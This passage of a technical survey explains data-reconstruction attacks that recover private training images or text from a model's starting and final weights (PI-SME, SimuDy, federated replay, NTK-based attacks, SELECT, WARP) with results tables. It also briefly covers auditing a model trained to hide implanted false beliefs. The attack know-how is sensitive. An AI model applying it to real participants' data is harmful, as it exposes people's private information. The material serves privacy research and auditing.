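Ghosh and Bhattacharya propose to match the average directly. Their October 2026 method, PI-SME, takes the Bézier curve from the early version of NL-SME and averages the gradient over its whole length:

mean gradient ≈ ∫₀¹ G(θ(t), X̂) dt

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at infinitely many points, so PI-SME uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for estimating an integral from a few well-chosen points called nodes:

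∫₀¹ G(θ(t), X̂) dt ≈ c₁G(θ(t₁), X̂) + … + cₘG(θ(tₘ), X̂)

The rule fixes the positions tᵢ and the weights cᵢ, and the weights add to 1. With m nodes, the result is exact whenever the gradient varies along the curve as a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less. With two nodes, the positions are 0.211 and 0.789, each 0.289 from the middle, and both weights are ½. Xia and colleagues, who derived a similar method differently, start the learned offset of their two states at the same value of 0.289.

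In each iteration, PI-SME calculates the gradient of the candidate images at every node, forms the weighted average, and compares its direction with that of θ₀ − θₙ. It then adjusts the images, the control point and the calibration factors together. Every node requires one more gradient calculation, which is the part of the attack that takes the most computation.

The tests used seven nodes and participants with 50 images and batches of 10. Twenty epochs gave 100 steps and 50 epochs gave 250. The PSNR in decibels was:

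| Dataset and steps | IG: gradient at the start | SME: one point on the line | NL-SME, early version: one point on a curve | PI-SME: seven points on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 steps | 15.01 | 21.88 | 25.77 | 26.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 250 steps | 12.28 | 18.26 | 20.29 | 23.20 |
| FEMNIST, 100 steps | 17.09 | 22.27 | 24.06 | 25.34 |
| FEMNIST, 250 steps | 13.64 | 21.35 | 23.14 | 24.37 |

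On CIFAR-100, the advantage over NL-SME grows from about 0.8 to 2.9 dB as the path gets longer, as expected if a single point represents a long path poorly. On FEMNIST, it stays at about 1.2 dB. At 250 steps on CIFAR-100, the typical pixel error is about 7% of the brightness range for PI-SME and 12% for SME.

More iterations didn't help NL-SME catch up. At 250 steps, its PSNR fell from 20.21 dB after 1,000 iterations to 19.26 dB after 7,000. The calibrated loss kept falling because the attack was adjusting the calibration factors, but the loss without calibration rose from 0.0147 to 0.0233 and the images got worse.

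The choice of seven nodes matters little. With 3 to 12 nodes, PI-SME scored between 26.49 and 26.73 dB at 100 steps on CIFAR-100, and between 22.97 and 23.36 dB at 250 steps. This suggests that the precision of the integral no longer limits the attack once it has a few nodes.

The table doesn't show whether PI-SME beats the current NL-SME. On the same dataset, the current NL-SME paper reports 26.12 dB at 100 steps, slightly below PI-SME, and 23.94 dB at 250 steps, slightly above it. The two groups ran separate experiments, so these differences are too small to show which method is better.

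### A test with the true path in hand

Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested the quality of the average separately from the search for images. They calculated the true mean gradient from a CIFAR-100 participant's true images and full sequence of hidden weights, which a real attacker would not have. An attack that relies on one state of the true path can do no better than the state whose gradient is closest in direction to this mean, so they checked every state and recorded the smallest cosine loss. They then fitted a Bézier curve between the endpoints and measured the same loss for the average gradient over its nodes.

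| | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best single state on the true path | 0.0242 | 0.0446 |
| Two nodes on the fitted curve | 0.0079 | 0.0136 |

The best real state is off from the mean direction by about 13 and 17 degrees, and the two-node average is off by 7 and 9. A third node brings a small further improvement, and additional nodes make little difference. The best single state is 44% of the way along the path at 100 steps and 71% at 250, so no fixed position would suit every run.

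The comparison is biased towards the curve. Ghosh and Bhattacharya describe the curve as using only the two endpoints, but they chose its control point using the private images and the true mean direction. The control point has as many adjustable numbers as the network has weights. They fitted these numbers to reduce the same loss that the table reports, while the single states had no adjustable numbers.

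The test shows that no single state on this participant's path has the right gradient direction, so even someone who knew the whole path couldn't pick one that does. It can't show how much of the curve's advantage comes from averaging and how much from the freedom to leave the path. The separate tests by Xia and colleagues are more useful for that. Moving one state off the line gained 3.5 dB, and adding a second state gained another 1.1 dB.

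### Where the approximation breaks down

All these results assume that the attacker already has the labels, the class of each image. Participants don't send labels, but earlier methods can often infer them from the change in the network's last layer. Ghosh and Bhattacharya recover them this way and then hold them fixed, while Xia and colleagues supply the true labels in their main tests. A wrong label would make the attack search for an image of the wrong class.

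The last layer also helps to explain why batches with few classes might be harder. This layer turns a list of features h into one score per class. For one image, its gradient is the product of h and a list r of prediction errors, the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct, then r = (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The errors always add to zero, so with C outputs only C − 1 of them can vary independently. A gradient over k images is a sum of k such products, which limits its rank, the number of independent directions it contains:

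rank ≤ min(k, C − 1)

Ghosh and Bhattacharya apply this bound to the change over the whole path. The limit C − 1 still holds, because adding matrices whose columns sum to zero gives another matrix whose columns sum to zero. The limit k generally fails, because an image's features and errors change as the weights move, so the same image can contribute a new direction at every step.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya then reduced the number of CIFAR-100 classes from 100 to 10. All three surrogate attacks got worse, and PI-SME's lead over NL-SME widened from about 0.8 to 4.2 dB. The rank bound explains this only if the network also has fewer outputs. A network that keeps its 100 outputs has prediction errors on all of them, even when the participant's images come from ten classes, so the limit stays at 99. They leave the sharp fall in quality as an open question.

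The networks are also small. Apart from Song and colleagues' ResNet18, the main experiments use classifiers with two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers. Xia and colleagues include a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it processes each image as a single patch, and they leave larger transformers to future work. The search also gets harder with more private data. Zhu and colleagues found that SME's images got worse as the participant's collection grew from 50 to 200.

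Most tests start from random weights, which make the attack easier. In a FEMNIST experiment by Xia and colleagues, all six attacks produced worse images after 20 rounds of federated training than at the start. An early version of their paper reports that image quality fell from 28.59 dB in the first round to 8.05 dB in the twentieth, but the participant had also switched from SGD to AdamW by then, so the test can't separate the effect of training from that of the optimizer. Zhu and colleagues had already warned that an optimizer such as Adam might interfere with SME, whose justification assumes that every update follows the gradient.

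### A useful path need not be the true one

The attacker doesn't have the hidden states, so none of these loss functions can measure how close a surrogate is to them. PI-SME's loss also doesn't enforce the update rule that produced the path. In full-batch training, every step moves against the gradient at its starting point. PI-SME requires only that the gradients along its curve average to the right direction, regardless of the curve's own direction at each point.

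In the two-weight example, a curve with its control point at (−0.40, 0.61) gives almost exactly the right average direction, but u falls to about −0.09 along it before returning to its final value. In the real training, u never dropped below zero. Many other control points match the direction equally well, so the endpoints don't determine the curve even when the attacker has the correct loss function. The penalty on P pushes the fit toward straighter curves, but the real path wasn't necessarily close to straight.

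Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their learned states need not match the hidden ones. The surrogate is a tool for reconstructing images, and a good PSNR is evidence only about the images. In the early version of NL-SME, the curve without its penalties and calibration reached 19.08 dB, compared with 21.36 dB for SME's straight line, so a more flexible path didn't by itself give better images.

A close match to the weight change doesn't guarantee good images either. When Zhu and colleagues tested 50 CIFAR-100 images and 100 steps, an attack that simulated every step matched the change more closely than SME did (a cosine loss of 0.018 against 0.047) but produced worse images (19.5 dB against 21.7 dB). Zhu and colleagues suggest that different data might take the weights from the same start to the same end.

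## Replaying training until it lands on the known final weights

An observer can try to regenerate the hidden training steps rather than replace them with a surrogate. The observer invents a dataset, trains on it from the known starting weights, and compares the result with the known final weights. They then adjust the dataset to bring the result closer to those weights and train again, often thousands of times. Unlike a surrogate path, the full trajectory from each run consists of actual training steps.

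### Very wide networks need no replay

In a network with very wide layers, each weight barely moves during training, so the gradient of the network's output on a given example hardly changes. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, use it to attack networks trained with the squared error. For this loss, an example's gradient is its output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. If only the errors change, the whole run collapses into a weighted sum over the k training images:

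θₙ − θ₀ = α₁∇f(x₁) + … + αₖ∇f(xₖ)

Here ∇f(xⱼ) is the gradient of the output on image j at the starting weights, and αⱼ is the accumulated prediction error on that image over the run. Suppose the only training image has a starting output of 0, a target of 1, and an output gradient with a squared length of 4. Moving the weights by a quarter of that gradient raises the output by ¼ × 4 = 1, so α is 0.25 however many steps training takes.

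The attack searches for images and values of α that minimise the squared distance between the two sides of the equation. It doesn't need the batch order or the number of steps. Loo and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, a distance of zero means the attack has found the entire training set. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and images scaled to unit length, and it doesn't guarantee that a search will reach zero.

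At finite width, the gradients do change, and the more they change, the worse the attack works. Loo and colleagues trained fully connected networks, 256 to 4,096 neurons wide, on 20 to 500 images. With 200 handwritten digits and a width of 1,024, reconstruction quality fell sharply after about the 80th-best image. Wider networks and smaller datasets gave better results, as did an artificial form of training that holds the output gradients fixed. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reports that the same attack reconstructed 23.2% of a dataset at width 1,024 and 95.2% at width 4,096.

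The attack recovers unusual images most easily. The network is slow to fit them, so their error stays large for longer, which makes their α larger and means they contribute more to the weight difference. When Loo and colleagues removed the 20 images that were easiest to reconstruct and trained again, others became easy.

Loo and colleagues also tried the attack on ResNet-18 classifiers they had fine-tuned on one to five images per class, and it recovered some images with limited quality. Tian and colleagues compared gradient directions between passes through the data. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 to 0.95 for small fully connected networks, depending on their width, and 0.60 for ResNet-18.

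A 2026 follow-up, *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, proves approximate recovery without assuming infinite width. The guarantee covers networks with a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer, whose output gradients never change. It also assumes the attacker solves the search problem exactly.

The same work includes a shortcut that doesn't depend on constant gradients. Because an example's gradient for a first-layer neuron is a multiple of the example itself, plain gradient descent without weight decay makes each neuron's total change a weighted sum of the training images, whatever path the training took. For 100 small colour photographs, the attacker can use these changes to find a 100-dimensional space that contains all of them, and search there instead of in the full 3,072-dimensional pixel space. On artificial data, this roughly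 halved the network width needed for a good reconstruction. The shortcut still gave reasonable results on photographs with a five-layer network.

### Differentiating through a training run

When gradients change direction, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, which makes the problem bilevel. The inner problem trains a network on candidate data X̂ from the start θ₀. The outer problem changes X̂ to bring the resulting weights, A(X̂, θ₀), closer to the true ones:

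minimise d(A(X̂, θ₀), θₙ) over X̂

A stands for the training run and d for a measure of distance. To improve the candidates, the attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would alter the final weights. A changed pixel alters the update in which its image appears, and the shifted weights then alter every later gradient. Each later SGD step multiplies the shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at that step. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients in ordinary training, can work backwards through all the steps without writing out these huge matrices.

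In the earlier two-step model with one weight, θ₂ = 0.09x₁ + 0.1x₂, the result of the search depends on the attacker's starting guess. The true examples are (1, 1), which give a final weight of 0.19. A starting guess of (0, 0) gives a final weight of 0. Because the derivatives are 0.09 and 0.1, gradient descent raises both examples in that proportion and stops at about (0.94, 1.05), close to the true examples. An attacker who starts at (2, 0) instead stops at about (2.05, 0.06). Both replays reach the correct final weight, so the attacker can't tell from the weights which answer is closer to the true examples.

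### Replaying a federated participant's training

Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, replayed a participant's private training steps on the server. The server doesn't know the batch order, so their attack splits the images into batches at random and keeps that split throughout. They found that most splits led to similar weights at the end of an epoch.

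The attack also gives each epoch its own set of candidate images. With 50 real images and ten epochs, it adjusts 500 candidates, although each real image should appear once in every set. The attacker doesn't know which candidates in different epochs represent the same image, so the attack compares the sets using quantities that don't depend on the order of the images. For handwritten characters, it penalises differences between the average images of the epochs. For colour photographs, it passes the candidates through random filters and compares the maximum at each position between epochs. At the end, it matches similar candidates across epochs and averages each group into one image.

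They tested the attack on 100 participants per dataset, each with 50 images. Every participant trained a small, randomly initialised network for ten epochs in batches of five, which makes 100 steps. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 dB for FEMNIST or 19 dB for CIFAR-100:

| Attack, with known labels | FEMNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient at the start | 8.3% | 0.4% |
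| Replay, same candidates in every epoch | 59.9% | 15.7% |
| Replay, separate candidates for each epoch | 50.6% | 56.4% |
| Replay, separate candidates and order-independent penalty | 65.5% | 58.8% |

When the attack also had to infer how many images belonged to each class, the full method recovered 48.5% of the FEMNIST images and 46.0% of the CIFAR-100 images.

More training can make this attack more successful. On FEMNIST, the share of recovered images rose from 42.3% after one epoch of ten steps to 63.1% after five epochs, which Dimitrov and colleagues attribute to the repeated use of each image. But the benefit has limits. With single-image batches, ten epochs took 500 steps, and the attack recovered 49.5% of images on FEMNIST and 12.2% on CIFAR-100. The recovered share also fell as the shared model improved, from 65.5% in the first federated round to 38.4% in the eleventh.

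The replay doesn't have to match the real run closely. In one test, the participant trained for five epochs of ten batches, but the attacker assumed 50 epochs with all the images in one batch. The attack still recovered 52.0% of the images, compared with 63.1% when the attacker knew the correct settings.

Surrogate methods have since surpassed these results. After 100 steps on FEMNIST, the full replay averaged 21.5 dB, and Ghosh and Bhattacharya's curve later reached 25.3 dB. The comparison is only approximate because they used twice the batch size and number of epochs.

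### SimuDy

Tian and colleagues applied replay to deeper networks in 2025 with a method called SimuDy, short for "simulation of training dynamics". The attacker knows both endpoints and the size of the dataset. In the basic version, the attacker also knows the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. SimuDy then works as follows:

1. It fills the candidate images with random noise, assigns the same number to each class, and divides them into batches.
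2. It trains on them from θ₀ for the full number of epochs, which gives simulated final weights θ̂ₙ.
3. It calculates the loss 1 − cos(θ̂ₙ − θ₀, θₙ − θ₀) + α·TV(X̂), where cos is the cosine similarity.
4. It differentiates this loss through the whole simulated run, adjusts the images, and returns to step 2.

TV stands for total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours smooth images, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a test with 20 images, the average SSIM was 0.314 with the best setting and 0.184 without the penalty. Replacing the cosine loss with the ordinary distance between the two sets of final weights lowered the average to 0.244.

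In step 2, SimuDy also clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. At first, the noise images can produce gradients large enough to make the simulated training diverge. Natural images generally produce smaller gradients, so clipping also steers the search towards natural images.

An attacker who doesn't know the training settings can fix a batch size and try several learning rates. They don't need to finish every search, because the loss after 50 adjustments of the images indicates which rate will work best. Tian and colleagues tested this on 60 images with a true batch size of 20. Guessed batch sizes of 12 and 32 gave images about as good as the correct value did, as long as the attacker tuned the learning rate to match. An epoch takes three steps with the true batch size, but five with batches of 12 and two with batches of 32, so the attacker can get good images even when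 the simulated path has the wrong number of steps.

### Quality and dataset size

Tian and colleagues first compared SimuDy with the linear attack of Loo and colleagues on a fully connected network trained from scratch on 100 images. SimuDy reached an average SSIM of 0.337, and the linear attack 0.138. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on small subsets of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | SimuDy, SSIM | Linear attack, SSIM | SimuDy, memory | SimuDy, time |
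|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.314 | not reported | 4.3 GB | 1.1 hours |
| 50 | 0.198 | 0.077 | 10.5 GB | 6.1 hours |
| 60 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 12.7 GB | 8.5 hours |
| 80 | 0.217 | 0.046 | 15.7 GB | 12.8 hours |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 19.0 GB | 13.7 hours |
| 120 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 22.3 GB | 15.4 hours |

The scores fall as the dataset grows, but not steadily. Each is a single reported average, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. An SSIM of 0.12 is low, though Tian and colleagues count about 80 of the 120 images as reconstructed. Some of those show a recognisable object without matching the original closely.

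The method also worked with ResNet-50, a deeper network, and on photographs of house numbers, with SSIM scores of about 0.21 in both cases. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, so Tian and colleagues had to add a loss term to put the patches in the right places. They then reconstructed ten photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

They also tested what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong dataset size. The true set had 40 images. With 20 candidates, the cosine loss stayed around 0.2, whereas good reconstructions always got below 0.1. Some candidates blended two training images, such as two different frogs. With 60 candidates, the loss fell to about 0.08. Forty candidates resembled the real images, and the other 20 were odd-looking pictures with much smaller gradients. An attacker who doesn't know the size should therefore overestimate it.

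In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust the number of candidates during the search. When the search stalls, their method replaces a candidate with two copies that share its weight in the sum, and moves them apart in a direction that lowers the loss. This can help even when no small change to the original candidate would. The method improved several existing attacks, including the linear one. They apply it to attacks that match a weighted sum of gradients, so its value for a full replay is untested.

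### More weights than pixels

Tian and colleagues call the reconstruction problem over-determined because a network usually has far more weights than its training set has pixel values. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while 120 CIFAR-10 images contain 368,640 pixel values. By count alone, the weights could determine about 3,600 images, but in the experiments, reconstruction quality dropped sharply between 80 and 100 images. This drop alone doesn't disprove the claim, since the search may have failed to find the right answer.

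But the equations can also be redundant. Suppose a two-layer network has no activation function, takes a single number as input, and trains with the squared error on all its examples at every step. If the examples share one label, the gradient depends on them only through their number, their sum and the sum of their squares. The examples 1, 2 and 6 have the same sum (9) and sum of squares (41) as 0, 4 and 5, so training on either set from the same start gives identical weights after every step. Widening the network can add any number of equations, but they never distinguish the two sets.

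Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for equations that hold at the end of training in certain networks. With linear or quadratic activations, the equations don't determine the individual examples, however wide the network is, and the same is true of a single gradient. With cubic or higher-power activations, the equations generally determine the examples that appear in them, if the network is wide enough and the examples are independent. The equations apply to final weights, not to a replayed run, but the result shows that the form of the network matters as well as the number of weights.

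The number of weights can still matter where a theorem connects it to data reconstruction. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) proves one for networks with a fixed random first layer. If such a network has many more trained weights than there are numbers in the dataset, any examples whose features span those of the training set must lie close to the training examples. No such theorem covers a ResNet trained in shuffled batches.

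SimuDy's results suggest that quite different images can fit the weights about equally well. A cosine loss of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees between the simulated and true weight changes, so even the good reconstructions don't reproduce the change exactly. The 60-image set matched well even though 20 of its images had no real counterpart. The starting guess also affects the result, as in the one-weight model. When Tian and colleagues started the search from other photographs instead of noise, it recovered the main objects, but a reconstructed cat that started from a picture of a white dog kept an overly bright background. They suggest that backgrounds have little influence on the classifier's output, so changing them barely affects the gradients.

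### Memory and computing time

Differentiating through a run requires storing the intermediate results of every simulated step until the backward pass reaches them. SimuDy's memory use grew by about 180 MB per additional image, reaching 22.3 GB at 120 images on a graphics card with 24 GB. At the same rate, 1,000 images would need about 180 GB, and more epochs would increase memory use further.

The problem is far worse for language models. A copy of 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 14 GB, so keeping one copy for each of 2,100 fine-tuning steps would take about 29 terabytes, plus whatever else the backward pass needs. The attacker can save memory by storing only some of the states and recomputing the rest, but this takes more time.

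Time is also a constraint, because every adjustment to the images requires a new training run. Tian and colleagues ran one search for 30,000 iterations. Going from 20 to 120 images multiplied SimuDy's running time by more than 14. The federated replay is also slow. Dimitrov and colleagues' 100-step FEMNIST experiment took 4.25 hours, compared with a quarter of an hour for the single-gradient attack. A server can save the participants' weights and run the attack later, so a delay of hours doesn't necessarily protect them.

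### Why text is harder

Words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixel brightness can, so a replay attack on text has to adjust the words' embeddings and convert the result back into real words. A small error in an embedding can produce the wrong word. Text also has no direct equivalent of the smoothness penalty that helps with photographs. Trying every possibility is impractical because a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows more than 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten words.

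These difficulties don't rule out replay for short sentences. Tian and colleagues applied SimuDy to TinyBERT, a small language model that they had trained to classify sentences. In the 15 examples they give, SimuDy recovered five sentences word for word. Most of the other reconstructions contain many of the right words in the wrong order. For example, "Andy promised that we would go" became "we promised that andy would go", which reverses who made the promise.

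The examples don't show what share of a larger text collection the attack could recover. The bigger obstacle is still the memory needed for a long run on a large model. For large language models, researchers have instead selected likely training texts from existing collections or, like Huang and colleagues, estimated only the mixture of text types.

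## Inferring text and data mixtures from a base model and its fine-tuned version

Developers of open-weight language models often publish a base model, trained to predict text, alongside a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares such pairs and finds that fine-tuning changes almost every part of the network. Only 2 of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B are identical in both versions, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B are. The average change, relative to the size of the original weights, ranges from 0.6% for one Mistral model to 11–16% for the Llama 3.2 models.

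The weight difference is large enough to hold much of the data. Morris and colleagues note that a fine-tuning dataset may take up less than a gigabyte, while a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. But replay is impractical for large language models, so researchers have set easier goals, such as finding existing text that has the same effect on the model, identifying the topics and facts it learned, or estimating how much of the data came from each source.

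### Choosing text that pushes the weights the right way

SELECT, the method of Morris and colleagues, doesn't write any text. It searches a large public collection for texts that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

1. The fine-tuned model labels every text in the collection. If it is a news classifier, it assigns each text the news topic it considers most likely, even when the text is a Wikipedia passage that fits none of them well.
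2. SELECT calculates the gradient of the loss on each labelled text, at several points between the two models. It uses only the last layer, which saves time and memory.
3. It compresses each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between vectors.
4. It picks texts one at a time, so that training on all of them together would move the weights in the direction of the weight difference.

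SGD moves the weights against the gradient, so a text x pushes the base model towards the fine-tuned one if this inner product is large:

−∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θₙ − θ₀)

Here ∇ℓ(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the loss on x at the base weights. The published formula omits the minus sign, so as written it would favour texts that push the weights away from the fine-tuned weights.

The points in step 2 replace the missing checkpoints. Like some of the image attacks, SELECT places them on the straight line between the endpoints. With a misplaced bracket in the published formula corrected, they are

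θ̂ⱼ = (j/P)θ₀ + (1 − j/P)θₙ, for j = 1, 2, …, P

The direction from each of these points to the final weights is the same as the direction of the whole weight difference, so the extra points give SELECT no new information about the path the weights took. They only change where SELECT calculates the gradients. This matters because training on a text may move the weights toward their final values at the start of training but not later.

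Picking texts one at a time avoids near-duplicates. Suppose a model has two weights and the weight difference points along (1, 1). Two similar news stories would each move the weights by (3, 1), and a film review would move them by (0, 2). Their inner products with (1, 1) are 4, 4 and 2, so choosing the two highest scores gives both news stories. Those add up to (6, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with (1, 1). One news story and the review add up to (3, 3), which points in exactly the same direction as the weight difference.

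The published formula doesn't produce this behaviour because it only sums the inner products. Each text contributes the same amount whatever else SELECT has picked, so the best set is the texts with the highest scores. The order of picking matters only if the method compares directions or rescales the gradients. The experiments found large differences between SELECT and the highest-scoring texts, so the program presumably does something like this.

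### Substitutes for the training data

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples from each of several classification datasets. SELECT then chose 1,000 texts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. These are the accuracies of the resulting classifiers:

| Training texts | AG News (4 topics) | DBpedia (14 categories) | IMDB (2 categories) |
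|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Real data, 10,000 examples | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |

Much of the success on AG News comes from the labels. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, but training on random Wikipedia passages labeled by the fine-tuned model reaches 65.6% accuracy. Using gradients to select the passages adds another 14 points. But taking only the highest-scoring passages does worse than choosing at random, which Morris and colleagues attribute to those passages being similar to one another.

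The collection also has to contain suitable text. In a separate test, SELECT reached 79.2% for AG News with Wikipedia passages, close to the 81.8% it reached when choosing from AG News itself. With film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, it reached only 36.3%.

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models to predict web documents. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. For the model with 3 billion weights, perplexity was 3.31 after training on random texts, 2.30 on texts chosen by SELECT and 2.01 on the real data. A much simpler method, which picks the texts with the lowest perplexity and uses no gradients, reached 2.76. For the model with 1 billion weights, this simpler method reached 2.63 and SELECT 2.61, so using the weight difference helped very little there.

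SELECT's texts are useful, but they are hardly any closer to the originals than random ones. Morris and colleagues represented each text as a vector and calculated the optimal transport distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. For the larger Llama model, the distance to the real data was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for SELECT's. They suggest the difference is so small because the collection was already very similar to the real data. But the distance also barely changed on AG News, from 1.11 to 1.07, even though SELECT raised accuracy by 14 points there. To check the measure, they replaced the chosen texts with real ones, and the distance fell to 0.685. SELECT therefore mostly finds substitutes for the original texts, which is possible because different datasets can change the weights in similar ways.

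An attacker might do better if some of the real data had leaked into the public collection. When Morris and colleagues raised the share of real examples in the collection from about 10% to 90%, the texts SELECT chose became more useful and closer to the originals. Random selection would also pick more real examples as their share rises, so this trend alone doesn't show that SELECT can distinguish real examples from the rest.

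The optimizer used in the original fine-tuning also affects the result. In a test with the smaller Llama model, SELECT's texts gave a perplexity of 1.97 with SGD, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, compared with 3.42 for random texts. This order makes sense because Adam's rescaling hides part of the gradient signal and AdamW's weight decay hides more.

### Topics and facts in the models' predictions

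SELECT's texts may look nothing like the originals, but comparing the two models' predictions can still reveal some details of the fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the scores that the models give to each possible next token. With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then finds the tokens that appear in the most lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher score than the base model does, even in an unrelated text.

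Kocher and colleagues applied this to a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The token alone doesn't reveal the belief, but it gives an auditor something to ask about. In another model, fine-tuned on false facts about cake baking and comments in computer code, they separated the tokens for the two subjects by grouping those that rose together.

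Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recover more specific details by generating text. They start from an almost empty opening, such as "The", and score each possible next token as

(1 + β) log p_fine-tuned − β log p_base

where the two p's are the probabilities that the models give the token. With β = 1, this favours tokens for which p_fine-tuned²/p_base is large. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.3 in both models, while another has risen from 0.02 to 0.1. Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model would choose the first token three times as often. The new scores are equivalent to 0.3 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the method now prefers the token that fine-tuning made more likely. It also excludes tokens that the fine-tuned model considers very unlikely, so that the text stays coherent.

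The tests covered five sets of invented facts in each of four models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. A language model graded the output, and in 16 of the 20 cases the average grade was at least 4 out of 5, which generally meant that the output recovered at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The output also named Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert unrelated to the facts the researchers wanted to implant. Another language model had written the training documents and used her as an expert on all five subjects.

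Training data is easier to infer from narrowly fine-tuned models than from most others, because their training documents repeat a few facts many times. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned models and finds strong traces of the fine-tuning subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed those traces, so the results may not carry over to the broad fine-tuning that produces a chatbot. Kocher and colleagues' method was less affected by mixing and could still find relevant tokens when two thirds of the data was ordinary text.

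The generated texts can also reveal the parts of a mixture. Brzozowski and colleagues correctly named all four datasets behind a model fine-tuned on a mixture of reasoning problems. But the generated texts don't reliably show how common each part was. In the documents about cakes, Dr. Rodriguez appeared in 0.5% of the training texts but 49% of the generated ones.

### Estimating the proportions with WARP

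The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes two earlier ways to estimate a closed model's training data mixture. One uses the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of fragments, and the order of the merges gives clues about the mixture of text it was built on. The other estimates the mixture from the proportions of different kinds of text that the model generates.

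WARP, the July 2026 method of Huang and colleagues, uses the weight difference instead. The observer first lists the domains that the fine-tuning data might come from and collects sample texts from each. WARP then places 15 evenly spaced "pseudo-checkpoints" between the base and fine-tuned weights. At each pseudo-checkpoint θ̃, it gives every sample x an alignment score:

−∇ℓ(x; θ̃) · v / |v|, where v = θₙ − θ̃

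The score measures how strongly the sample would push the weights towards their final values, much as in SELECT. WARP rescales the scores at each pseudo-checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, then averages them within each domain. With four domains, the result is a table of 4 rows and 15 columns.

The difficult part is turning this table into proportions, since a domain can score highly either because it made up much of the data or because its samples produce large gradients. Huang and colleagues test two ways of converting the table. The simpler one averages each row and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A setting called the temperature strongly affects how far apart the shares are, though it doesn't change how the domains rank. If three domains average 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 37%, 33% and 30%, while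 a temperature of 0.1 gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

The second readout is a small neural network that predicts the mixture proportions from the table. To train it, the observer fine-tunes the base model on many mixtures with known proportions and calculates the table for each. This requires many additional training runs, though Huang and colleagues argue that the runs can be short and use little compute.

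To test WARP, the researchers treated the classes of four text datasets as domains. Each dataset had 3 to 10 classes, such as news topics or review ratings. For each dataset, they drew 40 random mixtures and fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 small on 5,000 examples from each mixture. The observer had 2,500 samples, divided equally among the classes. The trained readout learned from 32 mixtures at a time and predicted the other 8.

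The table gives the mean absolute error in the estimated shares, averaged over the four datasets. An error of 10 percentage points in every share would appear as 0.1.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| Softmax, straight line | 0.086 | 0.130 |
| Softmax, real checkpoints | 0.214 | 0.154 |
| Trained readout, straight line | 0.047 | 0.104 |
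| Trained readout, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The figures in its text differ slightly, and Huang and colleagues report best errors of 0.048 and 0.117 in their workshop abstract. TIES, an interpolation method that drops the smallest weight changes, performed about as well as the straight line, with errors of 0.046 and 0.109 for the trained readout.

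Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training data. The version used here counts an example as a member if fine-tuning lowered its loss by more than a set threshold, and estimates the mixture from the share of members in each domain. On BERT, this simple method clearly beats the softmax readout. The comparison may overstate its advantage, however, because Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that detected members most accurately, which an observer couldn't do without knowing the members.

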